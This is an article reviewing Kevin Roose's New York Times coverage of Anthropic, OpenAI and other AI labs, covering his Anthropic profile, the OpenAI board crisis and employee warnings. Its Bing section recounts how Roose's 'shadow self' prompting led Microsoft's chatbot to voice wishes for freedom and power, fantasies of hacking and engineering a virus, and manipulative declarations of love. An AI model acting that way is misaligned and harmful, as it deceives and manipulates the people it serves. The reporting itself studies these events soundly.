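# Kevin Roose's New York Times Reporting on Anthropic, OpenAI and Other AI Labs

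## What did Kevin Roose write about the AI labs, and in what role?

Kevin Roose (born 1987 or 1988) is an American journalist and author who wrote a technology column for The New York Times from 2017 to 2026. From late 2022 his main subject was artificial intelligence, especially the AI labs, which are the companies and research groups that train the most capable AI models. He wrote about the labs as a columnist, profile writer and news reporter, and interviewed their leaders on Hard Fork, the Times podcast he co-hosted with the technology journalist Casey Newton.

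The three labs that matter most here are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI began in San Francisco in 2015 as a nonprofit, with Sam Altman among its founders, and later added a for-profit arm in which Microsoft invested billions of dollars. It released ChatGPT in November 2022. A group of former OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021, in large part because they thought OpenAI had drifted from its mission. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind grew out of DeepMind, a London company that Demis Hassabis co-founded in 2010 and Google bought in 2014. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, and the combined lab, led by Hassabis, makes the Gemini models.

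Much of Roose's writing focuses on artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The term usually means a system that can match or exceed humans at any cognitive task, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR, 2025), though researchers have never settled on a definition. The San Francisco radio station KQED used everyday examples to introduce an interview with Roose, *Tech Writer Kevin Roose on the Trillion-Dollar Sprint* (2026): AI finds a recipe or summarises a contract, while AGI writes its own recipe, drafts the contract and drives the car. That contrast is out of date, since ordinary chatbots have written recipes and drafted contracts for years, and it illustrates how hard the term is to define.

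Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on people's values and intentions. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Its members became concerned about the danger from AI early, and many went to work on it. Roose wrote in his 2023 profile of Anthropic that every major AI lab showed some influence from the movement. A reader excerpted the profile at length on the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *NY Times feature on Anthropic*.

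### From Wall Street to The Shift

Before covering AI, Roose reported on business and did journalism in which he took part in the story. As a student at Brown University, he spent a semester undercover at Liberty University, an evangelical college, and wrote a book about it. In *Leaving The Times*, his farewell letter of June 2026, Roose recalled that a Times financial columnist emailed him because of the book. The year after they met, Roose was covering investment banks for the paper. By his own account, he was badly underqualified, and a bank executive once called his editor, screaming, because Roose had mixed up profit and revenue. He left for New York magazine, made a documentary television series about technology, and returned to the Times in June 2017.

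His column there, The Shift, covered technology, business and culture, and he often experimented on himself for it. In March 2021 he auctioned a column as a non-fungible token, a tradable digital certificate of ownership. It sold for $560,000, which went to a Times charity. He later spent a month with AI companions, and tried to manipulate chatbots into liking him. He also did conventional investigative work. *Rabbit Hole*, his eight-part audio series from 2020, followed a young man whom YouTube's recommendations had helped to radicalise, and was a finalist for a Peabody Award.

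Roose wrote both news reports and columns under the same byline. In a news report, the writer tries to keep personal views out, while a column is a regular signed article in which the writer may argue a view. Readers need to know which kind they are reading to decide what would count as an error. A news report that an employee signed a certain contract is either true or false, but a columnist's alarm can only turn out to be well or badly judged. Profiles fall somewhere between. In his profile of Anthropic, Roose described the company from visits and interviews, and also said which of Dario Amodei's arguments he found less convincing than the rest.

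### Hard Fork

Roose and Newton first pitched the Times a talk show about cryptocurrency and other enthusiasms of 2021. The Times declined, then gave them the slot that opened when the journalist Kara Swisher left her podcast there. Their podcast, Hard Fork, began in October 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Newton (2026) writes in *What was Hard Fork?* that the hosts had expected to cover an attempt to rebuild the internet on the blockchain. AI became the show's main subject instead, and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google became regular guests.

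By Roose's count, the show had interviewed "every major AI leader" by June 2026, including Altman twice, Dario Amodei twice and Hassabis three times. The guest list is not in doubt, and few journalists had one like it. Newton recalled that the hosts asked these guests from the beginning how they planned to build their systems safely. He was writing fondly about his own programme as it ended, and his fiancé works at Anthropic, which he discloses at the top of the piece.

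The podcast format suited a fast-moving subject. Roose told the interview podcast Longform that print articles "feel so permanent", whereas on a podcast he could admit he didn't know what to make of something and return to it in a month. This informality also makes Hard Fork harder to check than his written work, because guests speak at length in their own words and only the hosts' follow-up questions test their claims.

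### The Bing conversation

Roose became a figure in the AI story, as well as a reporter of it, through a column about Microsoft's search engine, Bing. In February 2023 Microsoft announced a new version of Bing with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, and opened it to a small group of testers that included Roose. He liked it at first, and wrote that it had replaced Google as his favourite search engine. On the evening of 14 February he spent two hours talking to the chatbot. Two days later he published *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023), along with the transcript.

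Roose began by asking about the chatbot's name, its rules and the abilities it might like to have. He then brought up the "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people hide and repress. The chatbot first answered that it was just a chat mode and did not know whether it had one. Roose pressed it to tap into that feeling and be "as unfiltered as possible". It replied with a disclaimer that this was "not the real me" and "just an experiment", then gave a long list of wishes, including to be free, powerful and alive. In response to further questions, it described fantasies of hacking and propaganda. At one point it wrote about engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear access codes, and a safety filter deleted the message.

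After about an hour, the chatbot wrote that its name was really Sydney and that it was in love with him. When Roose said he was happily married, it replied that he was not, and that he and his wife had just had a boring Valentine's Day dinner. He asked for help buying a rake to see whether it would go back to being an ordinary search assistant. It gave him links, then resumed declaring its love.

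The transcript differs slightly from the column. Roose typed the name Sydney himself in his third message and remarked that it was already widely known, but the column presented it as a secret that the chatbot volunteered in the second hour. He also quoted the list of wishes without the disclaimer that preceded it, though he told readers that he had prodded for the answer and that it was hypothetical. He wasn't concealing any of this, since he published the transcript, but it makes the episode look less spontaneous than many people who only heard about it would suppose.

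Roose gave much the same explanation. A language model produces text that fits what came before, so an hour of questions about dark desires makes a dark confession likely. The model's training data may well also have included novels in which an AI seduces a human. He wrote that Sydney was not sentient and could not do any of the things it described. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told him that the further a user teases a model "down a hallucinatory path", the further it gets from reality. Scott also said he did not know why Sydney had declared its love.

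Leading questions cannot fully explain the hostile replies, though, because other people got them too. GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023) reports that Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press, received messages comparing him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. Earlier, in November 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had called him "irrelevant and doomed", as Mollman reported in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (2023) for Fortune. Fortune could not authenticate those replies, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was the codename of a chat feature it had started testing in India in late 2020. Scott had told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab", but if the complaint was genuine, a user had already reported the problem to Microsoft three months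 earlier.

Microsoft responded by temporarily capping the number of exchanges in a conversation. Jordi Ribas, the vice president in charge of search, wrote that very long sessions could confuse the model and produce "a tone that we did not intend". The chatbot also now politely refused questions about Sydney or its own feelings. Ribas's explanation could account for a stray tone, but it was less adequate for a declaration of love, which Scott had already said he could not explain.

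The Times put the story on its front page. Newton, Roose's business partner, later credited it with bringing AI safety into the mainstream, and acknowledged that it also drew a fair amount of ridicule. The credit is probably generous, since the two are partners and ChatGPT had already started the public discussion. The effect on Roose is clearer. He wrote in the column that he no longer regarded factual errors as the biggest problem with these models, and worried instead that they would learn to influence people, perhaps to destructive ends. Alignment researchers had been saying something similar, and five months later he published his profile of a lab full of them. By then he was known for the Bing conversation. The person who posted the Anthropic excerpts on the Effective Altruism Forum introduced him as the man whom the chatbot had told to leave his wife.

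### The main pieces

His principal work on the labs, with the form of each piece, runs as follows.

| Date | Subject | Form |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | The conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot | Column, with transcript |
| July 2023 | Anthropic, from inside the company | Profile |
| November 2023 | The crisis on OpenAI's board | Column and podcast episodes |
| June 2024 | Dissenting employees at OpenAI | News report |
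| March 2025 | Why people underestimate AGI | Column |
| September 2026 | The feud between Altman and Dario Amodei | Book excerpt, in The Atlantic |

OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the table. Roose also covered Google. Hassabis came on Hard Fork more often than either rival, and the show notes at Longform list a July 2023 episode with a visit to Google's robot lab. It is harder to tell how much Roose covered Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese labs. None of them appears in the descriptions of the articles he features on his website, but that selection is weak evidence of how often he wrote about them over nine years.

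Roose stated his position most plainly in his March 2025 column, where he argued that almost everyone, including journalists, was underestimating AGI. The next month, CJR discussed the column in an article on the "AI hype cycle", alongside a similar warning from his Times colleague Ezra Klein. Sources in the labs and in government had told Klein that AGI would arrive within two or three years.

### After the Times

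Roose announced on 18 June 2026 that he would leave the New York Times in August, according to *Tech columnist Roose departing NY Times* (Roush, 2026). He and Newton wanted to own what they made. The podcast continued for some weeks after his planned departure, and Newton published his farewell to it on 17 September, the day before its final episode.

Roose and Newton own their new company, Machine Gods Media, in equal shares. Its first product is Machine Gods, a twice-weekly show about AI that began in October 2026. NPR, the American public radio network, distributes the show and sells its advertising. Roose told Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *Kevin Roose and Casey Newton partner with NPR*, "We are not doomers. We are not accelerationists." (Accelerationists want AI developed and spread as fast as possible.) The hosts call their approach "AI realism", and Newton and Roose (2026), in *Introducing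 Machine Gods*, place it between sceptics who think language models have critical flaws and investors who oppose regulation. Their position is not quite midway between the two, as they also wrote that the people now warning of catastrophe "have been right about a lot of things for a long time".

Roose's fourth book, *The AGI Chronicles*, came out on 6 October 2026. It covers 2015 to the present and, Roose says, draws on more than 150 interviews with insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to the summary accompanying NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026), one theme of the book is that the executives behind the technology have been fighting over its dangers for a decade or more. Roose ends the book worried that "we are running out of time to align [the machines] with our values".

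The book became a Times bestseller. Its reception is harder to judge, because NPR, which featured the book in November, is Roose's business partner, and The Atlantic, which ran the excerpt, now employs him as a contributing writer. Kirkus Reviews (2026), a trade magazine with no such tie, called the book "the best single explainer of how artificial intelligence came about" and found it dense in places but generally accessible. This is strong praise for the storytelling, but the review is a weaker check on the technical content, because the reviewer thought that AGI stood for "artificial generative intelligence" instead of "artificial general intelligence".

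## What did he find inside Anthropic, and how has that portrait held up?

After Roose became known for his frightening conversation with Bing's chatbot, Anthropic invited him to watch it prepare a new chatbot, Claude 2. He spent several weeks at its San Francisco headquarters, interviewing executives, talking to engineers and researchers, and sitting in on product meetings. *Inside the White-Hot Center of A.I. Doomerism* (Roose, 2023), published on 11 July 2023, described a company that had 160 employees, had raised more than $1 billion from investors including Google and Salesforce, and was afraid of what it was making. Roose told readers about the invitation and what had prompted it.

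He had expected an optimistic pitch about tutoring and medical research, but the employees, he wrote, "were more interested in scaring me". One said he routinely had trouble falling asleep because of AI. Over lunch, another predicted a 20 percent chance that a rogue AI would destroy humanity within a decade. Some compared themselves to Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, said some of them thought AGI, by which he meant systems as capable as a college-educated person, was "maybe five to 10 years away".

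The 20 percent figure came from one unnamed employee, and Roose counted it among the most apocalyptic predictions he heard. Ben Mann, a co-founder, told him "I'm actually not too concerned", and many others shared Mann's belief that alignment was a solvable problem. Anthropic gave better evidence of real fear in 2022. Months before ChatGPT came out, it built a version of Claude but gave up the chance to be first by keeping it private, because employees worried about misuse.

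Kaplan's forecast is for some time between 2028 and 2033, so nobody can judge it yet. If anything, the company's expectations have since grown bolder. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by April 2026 an Anthropic co-founder expected people would have to decide between 2027 and 2030 whether to let AI recursively improve itself. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which takes much more ability than most college graduates have.

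### Constitutional AI

Roose explained one technique in detail, because Anthropic gave it part of the credit for Claude's good behaviour. Constitutional AI is a way of training a chatbot, and he described it in three steps:

1. The developers write a list of principles, the constitution, and instruct a model to follow it as closely as possible.
2. A second AI model evaluates how well the first one follows the principles, and corrects it when necessary.
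3. Eventually, Anthropic says, the first model largely polices itself, and misbehaves less often than chatbots trained by other methods.

Anthropic borrowed some of the principles from the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights and some from Apple's terms of service. It wrote others itself, including an instruction to choose the response "most unobjectionable if shared with children". Its researchers told Roose that the method also made a model easier to understand and control.

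He could not tell whether they were right. He wrote that he had "no clue if it works" or whether Claude was as safe as advertised. In his own tests, Claude performed about as well as ChatGPT and Google's Bard and seemed to have slightly stronger guardrails. It also lectured him about his morals whenever he tried to bait it. He was right to admit his uncertainty, because a few weeks of testing by one person reveals little about how a model will treat millions of users. He might have added that the method relies heavily on the second model. If that model misjudges what a principle requires, training will pass the mistake on to the first.

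### The effective altruism ties

Rivals were more eager to gossip about Anthropic's links to effective altruism than about its technology. Roose wrote that no major lab embodied the movement's ethos as fully as Anthropic. Many early hires belonged to the movement, and much of the start-up money came from wealthy technology executives close to it, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, invested more than $500 million, a large share of the money Anthropic had raised by the following summer. FTX then collapsed, and he was awaiting trial for fraud when the profile appeared. Anthropic declined to comment on his stake.

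Both Amodeis rejected the movement's label but said they sympathised with some of its ideas. Roose answered with the example of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation in the movement that was entangled with Anthropic. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, was its co-chief executive, one of its senior officers sat on Anthropic's board, and most of its money came from Moskovitz, who had also invested in Anthropic personally. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic, but the company's relations with the wider movement worsened. By November 2026, Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, was describing an acrimonious split between the company and the safety advocates who had helped create it.

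### Should a worried lab stop?

The profile centers on whether Anthropic should be building these models at all. Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Roose that he appreciated the company's commitment to safety but worried that commercial pressure would push it to release bigger and more dangerous models. If a developer truly believes that language models carry existential risk, he said, "the only responsible thing to do is to stop" building more advanced ones.

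Roose put this and similar criticisms to Dario Amodei, who gave three replies. His practical reply was that researchers need powerful models to study the dangers of powerful models, and that if Anthropic never released anything, the models people actually used would not be the safe ones. His technical reply was that discoveries that make a model more dangerous often help to make it safer as well. He gave the example of Constitutional AI, which works only if a model understands language well enough to notice that it is breaking its own rules. His moral reply was that if everyone of good conscience refused to build AI, only people without such scruples would build it.

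Roose thought the moral argument might be true but found it less convincing than the others. It reminded him of the claim that only a good guy with a gun can stop a bad guy with a gun, which he had rejected elsewhere. He also noted that it assumed Anthropic's motives would stay pure as the race intensified, "even if its safety efforts start to hurt its competitive position".

Roose challenged the first two replies less, and even supported the practical one with an analogy, saying that nobody learns to avoid crashes in a Formula 1 race by practising in a Subaru. He should have questioned both more. The need to study powerful models doesn't by itself justify selling them, and a strong new competitor may make the other labs hurry. The technical reply relied on Constitutional AI, which he had just said he could not assess.

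The disagreement depends on what other labs would do if Anthropic stopped. If they would carry on at the same speed, its withdrawal would remove a cautious company and change little else. Liang's case is much stronger if one lab's restraint could slow the rest. The profile contains no evidence on this, and little was available in 2023.

Roose concluded that he had come to find Anthropic's anxiety reassuring. He argued that social media founders had worried too little, and that the world was still dealing with election interference and destructive algorithms. "A little more fear today might spare us a lot of pain tomorrow," he wrote. But fear helps only if a company still acts on it when caution becomes expensive.

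### The promise to pause

In September 2023, two months after the profile, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks from its models. It was the first company to publish such a policy, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Anthropic promised to delay models that might pose unacceptable risks. This partly met Liang's objection, because the company would keep building but would stop under stated conditions.

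Karnofsky had helped develop the idea before he joined the company. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he recalled wanting such policies to act as "forcing functions". A company that had publicly called a model unsafe to train without certain protections would have a strong reason to get those protections ready in time.

In February 2026 Anthropic loosened the promise. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that the company would no longer pause if it believed it did not lead its competitors. It replaced hard commitments with "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals, in wording reposted by The Greek Courier (2026), and said it would grade its own progress on them. Kaplan, who had explained the company's gloom to Roose in 2023, explained the change to TIME. *Anthropic drops safety pledge* (2026) quotes him as saying that unilateral commitments made little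 sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Karnofsky argued for the change because he thought the specific commitments had been a mistake and aspirational goals would work better. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated it as a question of trust, because one of the abandoned commitments was not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. GovAI's analysts preferred a company that was honest about its constraints to one that kept promises on paper but would break them in practice, but they feared that other labs would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

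Honesty has some value here, but the loss is serious. A promise to pause matters most when a company is level with its rivals or behind them, because only a company with a clear lead can pause and keep its place. Roose identified this problem in 2023, when he doubted whether Anthropic's motives would survive a threat to its competitive position. That doubt has held up better than his conclusion. Mann's hope for "a safety race", in which labs would compete to have the safest model, also looks weaker if GovAI's fear is justified.

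Anthropic held firm on some issues. That same month it was in a dispute with the Pentagon over Anthropic's usage policy, which bars using Claude for mass surveillance or for weapons that operate without human oversight.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Six weeks later, Roose reported in *Anthropic Claims Its New A.I. Model, Mythos, Is a Cybersecurity 'Reckoning'* (2026) that Anthropic had no plans to release Claude Mythos Preview widely, because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. More than 40 technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, would use it to find and patch flaws in critical programs. Kaplan told the Times that the aim was to raise awareness and "to give good actors a head start". The headline and text attributed the alarming claims to the company.

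Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, 99 percent of which were still open to attack on the day of the announcement, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*. One flaw, since patched, had been in an operating system known for its security for 27 years. In *Anthropic's Mythos is a wake-up call for AI*, Semafor's technology editor, Albergotti (2026), suspected that the change would be less dramatic than many people feared but agreed that the model was a step up in capability.

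The restriction lasted about two months. In June Anthropic released a version with guardrails for general use. The Trump administration responded by putting the models on an export-control list, which forced the company to disable access temporarily. In a guest essay for the Times, *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked why Anthropic could not have added the guardrails in April. He described the view that the earlier alarm had been a publicity stunt as the jaded interpretation.

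A fairly good answer to his question is that guardrails on one model do nothing to repair software that is already vulnerable, and the limited release gave defenders time to patch it before attackers had similar tools. Mowshowitz defended the decision on these grounds in *Claude Mythos #2* and thought every alternative "vastly worse". Like the unreleased Claude of 2022, Mythos supports Roose's portrait of a company that will sometimes delay a product out of fear. But a two-month delay is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause that Anthropic had stopped promising.

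### Why the founders left OpenAI

The 2023 profile covered Anthropic's founding briefly. A group of OpenAI employees "grew concerned that the company had gotten too commercial" and left to start their own lab. Daniela Amodei described the move in positive terms, as a vision for training large models with safety at the forefront.

Roose told the story again in September 2026, in the book excerpt The Atlantic published, this time drawing on internal emails and chat records as well as interviews. *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, by 龙 (Long Yue), summarised the excerpt at length for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. In Roose's new version, Dario Amodei left OpenAI mainly because he did not trust its leaders, above all Altman.

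The trouble began in 2017, when Elon Musk was withdrawing from OpenAI and the lab needed money. Five people told Roose that two of its leaders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, had come up with a "Countries Plan", under which governments would bid for rights to OpenAI's future AGI. That December, Amodei wrote to them that the plan would worsen an arms race and destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy. OpenAI disputes this account. A spokesperson told The Atlantic that the lab had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country.

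Amodei later came to believe that Altman had misled him twice, once about which customers were testing the GPT-3 model and once about a term he wanted in Microsoft's $1 billion investment contract. Altman said he did not remember the contract dispute, according to a second Chinese summary, 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026). In 2020 Amodei set out his conditions for staying, including a right for the safety team to veto product releases. OpenAI would not agree, and he left with six colleagues.

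Roose also reported criticism of the Amodeis. Former colleagues complained that Dario would end an argument by declaring his own option the morally right one, and people at OpenAI privately called the siblings power-hungry. A March 2026 Wall Street Journal article, carried by To Vima, had already traced the departures partly to personal wounds and fights over power and credit. Because both publications reported similar conflicts, this fuller account is probably closer to the truth than the tidy one of 2023.

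The "too commercial" explanation was not wrong, but it left out most of the story. The excerpt suggests this was partly because the founders and OpenAI had signed a mutual nondisparagement agreement as part of the separation, barring each side from criticising the other in public. The people Roose interviewed in 2023 therefore had a legal reason, as well as a commercial one, to stick to the uplifting version, and he was unlikely to get past it even with weeks inside the company.

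Anthropic's founders had planned a lab of about 50 people. The company's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and it was worth about $1.27 trillion at the close, according to *硅谷最昂贵的一场分手*, an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体.

### Are the warnings marketing?

In 2023 Roose mentioned sceptics who suspected the labs of stoking fear out of self-interest, and joked that anyone would be tempted to try a chatbot powerful enough to wipe out humanity, but he did not pursue the point. Three years later, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, that suspicion had become one of the main accusations against the company.

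Newport made the charge most sharply, calling the practice "doom trolling". He argued that if the labs believe their warnings, they must stop work at once and press others to stop, and if they don't, they are frightening millions of people for money. He asked readers to imagine Ford announcing that its trucks might soon burst into flames and that the company could do nothing about it. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* pointed out that in January 2026 Dario Amodei published a long essay on the risks of AI, and 17 days later Anthropic raised $30 billion.

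On 18 November, the day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, launched a petition along the same lines. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while it "races to build it first", and of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. It also said the company had "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for self-serving regulation, and concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

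The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and several AI safety researchers. Constantin (2026) noted in *'Not a safe AI company'* that accelerationists signed too. They can hardly object that Anthropic is going too fast, so the breadth of the list is better evidence that the signatories distrust the company than that they agree on the reasons for it. Some signatories run AI companies themselves. The charge about the pledges is accurate apart from the word "quietly", since Anthropic published the new policy and Kaplan defended it in TIME. A spokesperson had answered that criticism in February by saying the company had always expected to "rapidly iterate and improve the policy".

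The marketing charge is weak as an account of motive. In a 2015 blog post, years before OpenAI had a chatbot to sell, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, as Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* recalled. Amodei's email about an arms race was private and predates Anthropic by more than three years. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies and had nothing to sell, left the industry and accused them of "gambling with our lives". The timing argument also proves little, because Anthropic raises money so often that it will usually have issued some warning shortly beforehand.

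The warnings can also harm Anthropic. It told prospective investors that its position on safety might bring "political backlash", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). This is modest evidence, since companies list every risk they can think of in such filings. A sincere warning can still attract customers and investors, and Roose observed in 2023 that the obsession with safety had been good for Anthropic's image.

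If the fear is sincere, Newport thought that every reasonable ethical system would require the lab to stop, which is also Liang's objection. Amodei denies this, and his moral argument depends on rivals continuing regardless. On 12 September 2026 he publicly called on AI companies to slow down, and Altman was among the leaders who supported a voluntary slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). If Altman means it, Anthropic can't so easily cite its rivals as the reason it has to keep going.

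## What did he report about OpenAI's board crisis and its dissenting employees, and what was later confirmed?

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, and four days later it agreed to take him back. Roose covered the crisis in news reports, a column and podcast episodes. In June 2024 he reported that a group of current and former OpenAI employees thought the company was reckless. A quiet test of GPT-4 on Bing users in India links the two stories, though this became clear only later.

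### The board's five days

The board had this power because the original nonprofit still controlled OpenAI's for-profit arm, and the nonprofit's directors had to serve its mission of building AI that benefits humanity. They had no duty to make anyone money. That December, the Times reconstructed the crisis from interviews with more than 25 people in an account that the Star-Advertiser also ran, as *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. According to this account, an executive told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die. Helen Toner, a director, replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

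Departures had shrunk the board to six people. Three were founders of OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Toner, who worked on technology policy at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. On 16 November Sutskever and the three outsiders voted Altman out on a 15-minute video call, and told him the next day. Their only public explanation was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications" with the board.

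The directors who ousted Altman had acted in secret so that he could not organise against them, but he began to do so within hours. Microsoft, which had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to him and to any employees who followed. More than 700 of the 770 employees, even Sutskever, signed a letter saying they might leave unless the board resigned. Under the deal of 21 November, Altman returned as chief executive, gave up his board seat and agreed to an independent investigation of his leadership. D'Angelo stayed on the board and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

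Roose's news reporting on Sutskever has held up. He wrote that Sutskever had defended the firing to staff, denied that it was a "hostile takeover" and called it necessary to protect OpenAI's mission. Roose relied on a person briefed on the remarks, but The Information, which had a transcript of the meeting, reported much the same thing. The blog post *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (mjtsai, 2023) collected both reports as they appeared.

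### Was it about AI or about Altman?

In his column *A.I. Belongs to the Capitalists Now*, which the site Portside republished, Roose wrote that the crisis was "most importantly" a fight between two visions of AI. In one, AI is a tool like the steam engine that will make a lot of money for the businesses that use it well. In the other, it is closer to an alien life form that people must restrain before it kills them. Roose wrote that the first side, "Team Capitalism," won and the second, "Team Leviathan," lost.

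Some evidence supported this view. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, who all worried about where AI was heading, lost their board seats. The board had chosen Emmett Shear, a founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive, and he wanted AI development to slow from a speed of 10 to "a 1-2". The Times's reconstruction also described years of tension between people who feared the technology and people who saw profit and prestige in it. CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) similarly concluded that supporters of faster AI research "appear to have won the day".

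The column is weak as an explanation of the firing, though. It never mentions candour, the only reason the board had given. By then Axios had seen a memo in which Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff that the cause was a "breakdown in communications" and had nothing to do with safety. Lightcap needed to calm the company, so his memo is not strong evidence by itself. The December reconstruction is stronger. Altman had told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, according to people with knowledge of the conversations, and McCauley told them this was "absolutely false". OpenAI said that Altman remembered the conversations differently. Some directors concluded that he was trying to set them against each other, and the board fired him soon afterwards.

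Later evidence mostly supports that account. In April 2026 The New Yorker described memos that Sutskever, Dario Amodei and others had compiled at OpenAI as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations" (quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness*, 2026). The next month a jury in Oakland heard similar testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, said that Altman told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). McCauley testified that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman said (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

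No court has decided whether those doubts were justified. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury rejected Musk's claims after two hours because he had sued too late, and did not rule on their merits.

Candour and safety were hard to separate because some of Altman's alleged misstatements were about safety. In the winter of 2022, for example, Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal. Sutskever also combined the two issues when he told directors he did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI", according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which summarises a 2025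 article in The Atlantic.

A director who believes that AI could be catastrophic has more reason than most to want a truthful chief executive. Roose's two visions help to explain why the board cared so much about honesty, but Altman's conduct better explains why it fired him. Mowshowitz goes further in *OpenAI #12*, arguing that Altman's allies were largely responsible for spreading a false narrative about the crisis, often by exploiting effective altruism's bad press. Roose's column mentioned the movement, but that is not evidence that he got his interpretation from Altman's side. By June 2024 he had a better interpretation, writing that the board had voted to fire Altman "over concerns about his candor".

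### The column's forecasts

Roose expected Microsoft to gain a larger voice in OpenAI's governance, possibly with a board seat. Microsoft got a nonvoting observer's seat, which it gave up in July 2024. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had already disputed Roose's view that Microsoft was a winner. Prince thought Microsoft had been better off before the firing, when it had most of the financial benefit of OpenAI and could leave any embarrassments to OpenAI. The partnership was still financially promising for Microsoft, whose chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in 2026 that the company had targeted a $92 billion return on its investment, according to the Miami Herald.

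The column's forecast about the board was better. Roose wrote that any cautious voices on the new board would lack the old one's power to shut the company down in an instant. The nonprofit formally kept much of its power. OpenAI reorganised its finances in 2025, and its lawyer put the nonprofit's stake at about $200 billion during the Musk trial. Olson (2026) noted in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending* that a nonprofit board still controlled OpenAI, but she saw "little chance of another dramatic termination" because the new directors were pushing the company harder to deliver returns. The board could probably still fire Altman, but the events of 2023 showed how hard it would be to make a firing last.

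The column's worst forecast was about Anthropic. Roose noted that it was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a social purpose, and counted it among the "last vestiges" of an era when AI's builders tried to restrain the technology through corporate governance. Three years later, Anthropic was worth more than a trillion dollars. OpenAI had also adopted the same legal form, turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Roose was closer to right that efforts at restraint were fading, as Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause shows.

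### The employees who spoke out

Roose's news report *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*, published on 4 June 2024, described a group that included nine current and former OpenAI employees, who accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety and using harsh contracts to keep its workers quiet. The NZ Herald carried the original version.

Roose named five of the nine, all former employees: Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher and one of the organisers; William Saunders, a research engineer; Carroll Wainwright; Jacob Hilton; and Daniel Ziegler. Current employees stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. Roose disclosed that some of the former employees had ties to effective altruism.

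The group's open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, has 13 signatories. Eleven came from OpenAI, while Roose counted nine in the group, so either some signed late or not every signatory belonged to the group. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

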